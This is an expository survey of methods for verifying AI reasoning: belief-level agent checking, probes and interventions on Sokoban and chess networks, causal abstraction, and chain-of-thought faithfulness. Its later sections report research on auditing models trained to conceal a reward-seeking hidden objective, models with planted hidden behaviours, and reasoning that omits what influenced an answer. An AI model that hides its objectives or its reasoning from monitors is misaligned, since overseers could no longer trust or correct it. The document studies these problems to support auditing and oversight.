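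Dennis and Fisher describe an agent that chooses among tasks proposed by a planner. If a person seems likely to walk into danger, the planner suggests points where a robot could intercept them. A simulator predicts the outcomes, and the agent ranks the tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put preventing harm to humans before the robot obeying orders or protecting itself. The agent's beliefs include comparisons such as "task 1 is better than task 2 under the first law".

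Model checking covered every combination of these comparisons for two or three tasks. It confirmed, for example, that the agent chose a task that violated the third law only if all the others violated the first or second. This result concerns why the agent made its choice, but it covers only the tasks on the list. If the planner overlooked a better point of interception, the agent's beliefs would not show it.

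If a planner writes new plans while the agent is running, earlier verification will not have covered them. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes a design for agents such as a Mars rover whose usual route is blocked. A planner looks for a replacement action, the agent inserts it into its plan, and AJPF can check the new plan before the rover uses it. If no existing action will do, the rover can learn a description of a new one. Stringer and colleagues note that the learning algorithms could not be verified directly, and that the design may not suit systems such as drones, for which learning from failure is unsafe.

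### Neural networks and belief stores

A neural network that drives a car stores numbers, none of which is labelled as a belief such as "safe". The formula □ (A accelerate → B safe) is therefore neither true nor false of the network until someone defines which patterns of activity count as that belief. A verifier can still check what the network does, but checking claims about outcomes again requires a model of the surroundings, which the belief-level method was meant to avoid. Dennis and Fisher say that formal verification of purely learned ethical reasoning may be beyond current capabilities. But if a system learns explicit rules, existing methods can check those rules.

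Some recent designs combine a neural network with an agent that follows explicit rules. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting generative models propose beliefs and draft plans, while the rule-based agent decides whether to adopt them, monitors their execution and revises them. An "adoption filter" can require a feasibility check or human approval before a proposed goal becomes an intention.

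The method of Dennis and colleagues suits this arrangement, because a verifier can treat the language model as one more source of unpredictable input. Suppose an agent may make a payment only if it believes that a manager has approved it. A model checker can try every combination of the language model's proposals and the manager's approvals and confirm □ (A pay → B approved). If the language model can also add the belief "approved", for instance after misreading an email, the proof is still valid but much less useful, because the agent could make a payment that nobody had approved.

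In other designs, the network does more of the reasoning. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes agents in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions, while the BDI structure gives people a framework to inspect. In one system, NatBDI, beliefs and plan conditions are ordinary sentences. A network trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another determines whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's condition.

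In Gwendolen, fixed rules determine what follows from the stored beliefs, and AJPF relies on these rules. In NatBDI, what follows depends on a network, which might accept "the stove is off" as a reason to leave the kitchen but reject "someone has switched off the stove". A model checker could explore both verdicts every time, but that would include runs in which the network is wrong, and many useful properties would fail.

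A standard format can make an agent's stored beliefs easier to examine. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) provides a shared vocabulary for describing mental states in a form that programs can query, and it is meant to work with language models as well as logic-based agents. When a running agent system uses this vocabulary, people can look up what the agent has recorded as a belief or an intention.

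When a language model chooses the actions, though, the record may not match the information the model uses. A household agent might store "the stove is off" while activity inside the network represents the stove as on and determines what the agent does next. A proof about the stored sentence would be grounded in Wooldridge's sense, since the sentence is part of the program's state. But a verifier would have to examine the network's internal activity to learn what it represented when it chose the action.

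## Finding search state inside trained networks

A programmer who writes A* knows where the program stores its open list. But training a neural network only adjusts its weights until its outputs score well, and nobody assigns a meaning to its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. To find out whether the network searches and what it has found so far, researchers have to work out which activations carry that information.

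### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually read activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. They run the network on many inputs, record its activations, and label each recording with the fact to be predicted. A *linear* probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be computing the information itself. If the activations contain a copy of the road map, a powerful enough probe could calculate the shortest route from them, even if the network never does. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes given only the network's input.

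The information may also have no effect on the output. Suppose a programmer gives the stored-table agent a debugging display that shows the lists A* would have had at each step. The display would be correct, but the agent would still get its answer from the table.

An *intervention* separates these cases by changing the stored state. After step 2 on the five-town map, the open list contains B at 6, G at 7 and D at 9. If we change B's entry to 8, a program that uses the list will take G next and return S-A-G, while the agent with the display will still return S-B-G. In a network, researchers change activations instead of list entries and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

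### A network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have applied both methods in detail to networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training was *model-free*, meaning it learned from rewards without an explicit model of the game, and it had no built-in search procedure. DRC networks solve more puzzles with extra computing time before they move. This suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might have the same effect.

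The board has 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square, and it updates all the layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues suspected that it stored its plan square by square, so they probed for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square later and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
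- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. A probe for one square receives the 32 numbers in the network's memory for that square and has 160 weights, 32 for each value. These probes predicted both concepts far better than probes given only the board. Adding the memory of neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network seems to store what will happen on each square in that square's own memory.

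When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some changed course after meeting an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra updates.

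To test whether the network used these arrows, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In one kind of level the agent walked the route, and in the other it pushed a box along it. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each kind had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. The table compares the results with those for random weights of similar size.

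| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better in every layer, which is strong evidence that the network uses this information when it chooses moves. The size of the advantage is less certain because each figure is an average over five probes, and the results for random weights had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points.

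### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another DRC network and found that they could read its plan without probes. In each of the network's three layers, the 32 numbers per square form 32 *channels*, each a grid the size of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as "path channels", which hold future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

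Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone does not explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's action by editing the channels. Editing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for an earlier probe. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. So a probe can pass an intervention test and still partly misidentify where the network stores something.

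Because the plan is in identifiable channels, the researchers could examine the weights that connect them. These weights form *kernels*, small grids of numbers that the network applies in the same way at every square. The plan develops as follows:

1. Some kernels respond to the agent, boxes and targets by activating the first few squares of possible paths beside them.
2. *Plan extension kernels* lengthen each path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Other kernels make the path turn, but their weights are smaller, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
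3. Walls produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets an alternative grow.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The third step is a form of backtracking. On one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target ran into a wall and faded, and another path then reached the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network kept a plan that went through the wall. In positions from 512 levels, the same change stopped the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other functions.

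### Comparing the network with A*

The ends of the growing paths resemble an open list, because they mark places that the search has reached but not yet gone beyond. The procedure is otherwise quite different from A*, which expands one entry at a time, in order of f. The network extends many paths at once from both ends, and Bush and colleagues compare it to parallelised bidirectional search. Each state in a conventional Sokoban search would also be a complete arrangement of the agent and boxes, whereas the network stores directions for individual squares.

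The path channels do not record the length of a path either. The network normally finds short routes because they take fewer updates to connect. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting it with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. It chose the longer path, but it chose the shorter one when the longer path had three squares left instead of two. A behaviour model that described the network as a shortest-path finder would fit most ordinary play but would get the first of these results wrong.

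Whether an auditor can tell that the agent considered another route depends on when they look. A* still has D on its open list when it returns S-B-G. In a Sokoban level with two equally good routes, both appear in the path channels at first, but the slightly stronger one suppresses the other within the first two steps, so an auditor who read the channels after that would not see the rejected route. When the researchers removed the kernels that caused the suppression, both routes remained visible.

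Knowing the mechanism also explained why the network, which was trained on 10 × 10 boards, could solve one particular level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. Activity in the path channels faded after about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 allowed the network to solve the level at 40 × 40. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, this could make the plan chaotic.) Tests on 10 × 10 boards would not have revealed the problem.

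The explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network switches between boxes. Sometimes moving the agent by one square changes the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers found the same main features in four more networks from separate training runs, but all five have the same design and play the same game.

### Chess and language models

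Earlier evidence came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the chess engine Leela's neural network, which can propose a move without running the engine's separate search program. They used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another run and measures the effect on the output. In tactical puzzles, patching activations at the squares to which pieces would move later in the solution had an unusually large effect. But the study followed only one line of play per puzzle, so it did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what people usually mean by search.

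Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the chess network considers several sequences of moves. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied a lot between positions.

Even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the 2024 analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or something else in the network had overridden it. According to its subtitle, learned priors (the network's general preferences for some kinds of move) override the look-ahead. A verifier who correctly identified the search could therefore still predict the wrong move.

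The best-known result on language models concerns poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the line that would end with one of them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The model seems to hold a short list of candidates, but the result does not show that it runs a search that expands them step by step. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations apply only to the prompts studied, while an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

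### Causal abstraction

These studies test whether a simple algorithm describes what a network does internally. *Causal abstraction* is one way to define this precisely. A high-level algorithm describes a network if we can match the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's state so that swapping matched values has the effects the algorithm predicts.

More formally, let τ map network states to values of the algorithm's variables. If we change the network's state, let it continue and then apply τ, we must get the same result as if we had applied τ first, made the corresponding change in the algorithm and let that continue. Refinement and bisimulation only compare how systems behave without such changes.

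For example, in a simplified version of a standard test task, a network receives four numbers and must output whether the first pair and the second pair are alike, meaning that both pairs contain two equal numbers or neither does. One possible algorithm computes *left* (whether the first two numbers are equal) and *right* (whether the last two are equal), then outputs whether *left* and *right* have the same value.

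Suppose we think that a certain group of neurons stores *left*. We run the network on the numbers 4, 5, 6, 6 and record the activations of these neurons. We then run it on 1, 1, 2, 3 and replace the same neurons' activations with the recorded ones. The algorithm makes these predictions:

| Run | *left* | *right* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | true | false | false |
| 4, 5, 6, 6 | false | true | false |
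| 1, 1, 2, 3 with *left* from 4, 5, 6, 6 | false | false | true |

The output should change to true, although both original runs gave false. But it would also change if the neurons stored only the first number, because the network would then compare 4 with 1. To tell these apart, we can take the activations from 4, 4, 6, 7 instead. If the neurons store *left*, its value stays true and the output stays false, but if they store the first number, the network again compares 4 with 1 and the output becomes true.

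Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report the proportion in which the network's output matches the prediction. They call this the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

### When the mapping does the work

In a real network, the value of *left* may be spread across many neurons that also store other things. Researchers therefore apply a reversible transformation to the activations, swap part of the result, and undo the transformation. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

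Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task can match any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
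- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

The result resembles the earlier problem with Logan's definition of an architecture, where a contrived mapping could run A* itself and assign the resulting open lists to a look-up table. If a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough transformation can compute the values of the algorithm's variables from that state. After a swap, the transformation can produce a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. Interventions alone therefore don't solve the problem, because the mapping also determines what counts as the matching intervention.

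The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one task, models completed sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm whose single internal variable records which person the second sentence mentions. With non-linear transformations, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the equality task, an algorithm that computes *left* and *right* reached over 80% accuracy on random networks.

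An algorithm that stores a copy of the first input fitted less easily, and stayed at about 50% on the equality task with every kind of transformation. Additional experiments suggested that the non-linear transformations were not powerful enough in this case.

One reply is that a good mapping should work on new cases. The proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe that mapping as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained the transformation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input can expose some mappings that perform the computation themselves instead of finding it in the network.

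Another reply is to keep the restriction to linear mappings. As a language model with 410 million parameters learned the sentence task, the linear mapping's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, while a powerful non-linear mapping was almost perfectly accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this reply appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

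*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store variables this way, so the restriction could hide real structure in some networks.

The Sokoban evidence is fairly strong by this standard. Taufeeque and colleagues read individual channels, so the mapping can do little of the computation itself. Their explanation also carried over to larger boards and to networks from other training runs.

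### Several explanations of one network

A strict limit on mappings may still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check almost exhaustively. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse.

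The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first found 85 parts of it that could compute XOR on their own. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations. They then started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they differ in the steps or in where the network carries them out.

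The number grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations of parts of the network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not bring it down to one. Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies:

- An explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.
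- Stricter criteria could require an explanation to account for every part of the network's state, including the parts it leaves out.
- Researchers could ask for several independent kinds of evidence instead of a single score.
- The problem might disappear in large models trained on complex data. The paper replies that somebody would have to show this, and reports 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

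How much this matters depends on the claim a verifier wants to check. A verifier who wants to predict how the Sokoban agent will respond to a change in its path channels can use any explanation that gives the right prediction. But an auditor who wants to know whether an agent considered D can't rely on correct predictions alone, because two explanations could pass every test even though only one includes D among the candidates.

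### Whether internal access helps auditors

Researchers have also measured whether looking inside a model helps people or programs find out what is wrong with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high ratings from the automated graders used in its training, even where those ratings were mistaken, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

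This is weak evidence for internal access. If one of the four teams was bound to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, so the comparison does not show how much the weights alone helped. Researchers later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools, which help to read a model's activations, and a tool for searching the training data were both key to success.

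A larger study, *AuditBench* (2026), gave a less favourable result. It contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI investigator that tries to identify the behaviour with different sets of tools. The most successful tools needed no access to the target's internals. They used a second model to write varied prompts or the beginning of a reply for the target to continue. According to Anthropic's summary, which covers 13 sets of tools, tools that used internal access helped mainly with the easier targets. Some tools produced accurate evidence but did not improve the conclusions, because the investigator underused them or failed to separate useful results from noise.

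The benefit also depends on the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical language models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped uncover biases about race, but one of them, which steers the model by changing its activations, lowered the recovery score for biases about age by 0.21. Prompting alone worked better on models that mentioned their bias more often.

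Querying a network is sometimes enough to describe it or find its flaws. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same researchers, in which a language model with a calculation tool described small simulated networks equally well whether it saw their weights or could only query them. In the new study, on 32 models trained on data from a medical trial, an auditor using only queries found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many other problems that did not hold up when checked on the model, so its reports may be hard to rely on even though it missed few of the planted flaws.

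All these experiments use flaws that researchers planted, because otherwise nobody would know the right answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results can vary with how the researchers trained the flawed model. It is also unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with those that arise naturally.

*Pando* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. It points out that an internal tool can appear useful because it leads the auditor to ask better questions, even if prompts alone could have revealed the same behaviour. *Pando* therefore gives each method the same record of questions and answers, and varies whether the model explains its decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were missing or misleading, methods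 that trace which parts of the input most affect the output gave better predictions. Most of the other internal methods still failed, because their readings did not isolate the features the model's decision depended on.

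## Whether written reasoning reports the search

If a network wrote down its open list, an auditor would not have to decode its activations to learn whether it considered D. Researchers have trained some networks to print every open-list and closed-list operation before they answer. Ordinary language models also write out long reasoning in plain language. Whether an auditor can use such text in place of internal state depends on how the text relates to the computation that produces it.

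These networks are *transformers*, the type used in current language models. A transformer produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a number or another short piece of text. To choose each token, the transformer processes the problem and everything it has produced so far. Training makes the next token in each training text more probable, but doesn't require the network to compute it in any particular way.

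### Networks trained on printed A* runs

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, trained transformers to imitate A* on randomly generated mazes. Each training text contains a maze, a record of the A* run and the resulting route. In the record, a "create" line means that a cell goes onto the open list, and a "close" line means that it moves to the closed list. Both give the cell, its cost so far (g) and its estimate (h), with a "c" in front of each number. With town names instead of cells, the run on the five-town map looks like this:

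| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | create S c0 c5 |
| 1 | close S c0 c5, create A c2 c3, create B c3 c3, create D c5 c4 |
| 2 | close A c2 c3, create G c7 c0 |
| 3 | close B c3 c3, create G c6 c0 |
| 4 | close G c6 c0 |
| Route | plan S, plan B, plan G |

A reader can reconstruct both lists from this text. D has a "create" line but no "close" line, so it is still on the open list at the end.

When the training runs always broke ties the same way, the networks reproduced the entire text, thousands of tokens long, without one wrong token for more than 90% of new mazes. They also needed far fewer training examples than networks that learned from routes alone.

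Lehnert and colleagues then tried to shorten the search on Sokoban puzzles. They had a network write 32 texts for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan if it was shorter than the original, and trained the network on the result. After three rounds, the texts that led to optimal plans were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. Lehnert and colleagues call this a more efficient search, but they selected texts only by length and final plan, so the shorter texts did not have to record a search that would find the plan.

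*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also trains a model on A* runs, in this case to play a number game, but states that it does not assume the model implements A* internally or explicitly stores alternative search states.

### Replaying the lists

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, wrote a validator that replays a printed trace line by line and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if:

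- a line is garbled or refers to a wall;
- a new cell is not next to the last closed one;
- the network closes a cell that is not on the open list, or one that it has already closed;
- the network never closes the goal;
- the final route differs from the one the trace leads to.

None of these checks requires the network to close the open cell with the lowest f. On the five-town map, a trace could close S, A and then G at 7, return S-A-G, and pass, although A* would have closed B before G. The validator therefore accepts some searches that are not runs of A*, so its results may understate how many traces depart from A*.

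Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. One was trained on mazes without loops and another on mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. They tested both on 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds. On the kind of maze it was trained on, the first network found a correct route 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those routes came with a valid trace. The second found a correct route on its own kind 56.2% of the time, and only 81.1% of those routes came with a valid trace.

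The opposite also happened in 8.2% of the first network's responses across all five kinds of maze. Every list operation in these responses was legal, but the network then gave a different route from the one its trace led to.

Traces were less often valid on problems longer than those in training, which wouldn't happen with a program that runs A*. Another network learned from 50,000 mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct routes had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% did, and the share of its routes that were correct fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

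Valmeekam and colleagues also retested networks from the earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues, and again found many correct routes with invalid traces.

Trace length is also not a reliable sign of how much search a problem needs. On loop-free mazes like those in its training, the first network wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps, but this relationship disappeared on mazes with random walls.

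### Traces from unrelated mazes

In a further experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze still had its correct route but had the trace of a different maze. On the five-town map, the request "S to G" would be followed by a search of some other map and then the answer S-B-G.

The networks trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace. They usually began by closing a cell that was not on the open list, or by exploring a wall. Yet on loop-free mazes they found a correct route 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% after training on correct traces and 10.0% after training on routes alone. On mazes with random walls, they found a correct route 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% after training on correct traces. The advantage on mazes with random walls remained when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights.

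Reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results, didn't reliably improve the traces. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, the share of correct routes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Both figures rose for the network trained on loop-free mazes.

The results were different for Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Valmeekam and colleagues trained it further on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces in ordinary sentences. On a harder kind of loop-free maze, it found 99.3% of routes after training on correct traces, 78.2% after training on routes alone and 76.6% after training on shuffled traces. Shuffled traces did worse than routes alone on four of the five kinds of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others,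 but the results suggest that irrelevant traces may help only some networks and that the content of a trace can matter.

### Three claims about a written trace

People who treat a written trace as a record of a search may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The trace is a valid run of A* | Replay each operation, and check the costs and the order in which the network closes cells |
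| The trace causes the answer | Change the trace partway through, let the network continue, and see whether the answer changes |
| The trace describes what the network computed | Compare the trace with the network's activations, and change those activations |

A replay tests only the text, so the stored-table agent with the debugging display would pass it.

A valid trace can still support a proof about the task, regardless of how the network found its route, because it contains the lists that supply the optimality certificate for S-B-G. The check would have to go beyond the maze validator and also confirm that the costs and estimates are correct and that the trace includes every successor of every closed town.

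The shuffled traces show that a network can learn to find routes without writing a relevant search, but a network trained on correct traces may still use the search it writes. To test this, we could raise B's cost in the written trace, as in the earlier intervention on the open list, by changing "create B c3 c3" to "create B c6 c3", then let the network continue and see whether it switches to S-A-G.

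Even if the answer changed, the trace might not describe the computation. One argument that it must is that a standard transformer carries nothing from one token to the next that it could not recompute from the text, so in that sense the text is its memory. *State over Tokens* (2025) accepts a version of this. It describes reasoning tokens as carrying state that lets a process continue across separate cycles of computation, but argues that we should not interpret this state by reading the tokens as English. The same caution applies to the networks trained on shuffled traces. If their text helps them find a route, it can't do so by recording a search of the maze, because the cells they "close" may be walls.

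Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, tested whether a network's choices depend on the search state in its text. They trained small transformers on records of a program that solves logic puzzles by assigning "true" or "false" to one variable at a time and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. At each step, a separate program writes down the current search state. The network then either assigns another variable or backtracks, and whether it should backtrack depends only on that state.

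Phua and colleagues compared 28,420 pairs of situations with identical written states but different earlier steps. The network preferred the same next action in only 71.4% of them. On a graph-colouring task, it did so in 89.1% of 458 pairs. Some of these differences may be harmless, because several variables can be reasonable next choices. But in a separate test of the decision to backtrack, the network also relied on the earlier steps. The latest written state is therefore not a full account of the network's choice.

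The researchers removed this dependence by blocking the network's access to earlier steps. Given only the puzzle and the current state, the altered network solved 93.4% of puzzles, while the ordinary one solved 4.8%. The restriction guarantees that the network's choice depends only on the puzzle and the written state, but it doesn't show an auditor how the network uses them to choose.

Valmeekam and colleagues studied the maze networks' outputs, not their activations, so their results do not show whether a network trained on correct traces also keeps something like an open list internally.

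### Ordinary chain-of-thought

A language model's *chain-of-thought* is the reasoning it writes, usually in plain language, before it answers. A validator can't replay this text as exactly as it can replay an A* trace, because plain language has no fixed rules for what counts as a legal step. Researchers can still edit the text and see how the answer changes, if at all.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with questions a model had already answered correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, for instance by changing a number or asserting a wrong answer, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a fairly small open model, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

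The kinds of alteration differed between these sets, but difficulty seems to explain most of the gap. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the rate was about 4% on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. The model apparently relied on its written steps when it couldn't easily find the answer without them. This fits earlier findings, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it for the task and that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

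Jia and Mu claim only that the text affects the answer, not that it reflects the model's internal computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests why it might not. A transformer can work towards an answer in several ways in parallel, while the text presents one sequence of steps. In one example, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Most of this evidence comes from smaller models and may not apply to the largest ones.

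The text can also leave out something that influenced the answer. When *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) added a suggested verdict to the prompt, the answers of both models shifted noticeably, but the models seldom mentioned the suggestion in their reasoning. The influence may have passed through the activations at spaces and punctuation marks, where a reader would find nothing to interpret.

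*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the activations with the text more directly, by following how both change as the reasoning proceeds. The two changed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end. The method represents the text by its word frequencies, so it could not confirm a particular statement such as "I considered going through D".

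People who monitor a model for misbehaviour may not need its written reasoning to describe its computation accurately, as long as the text reveals the misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats this *monitorability* as a separate property from faithfulness and reports two case studies on open reasoning models. In the first, on security vulnerabilities, probes and changes to the activations gave evidence that the models represented the relevant information and that it affected their output. However, a monitor that also had the correct answers did no better than one that always chose the most common category. In the second, the models received a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind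 the change.

Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.
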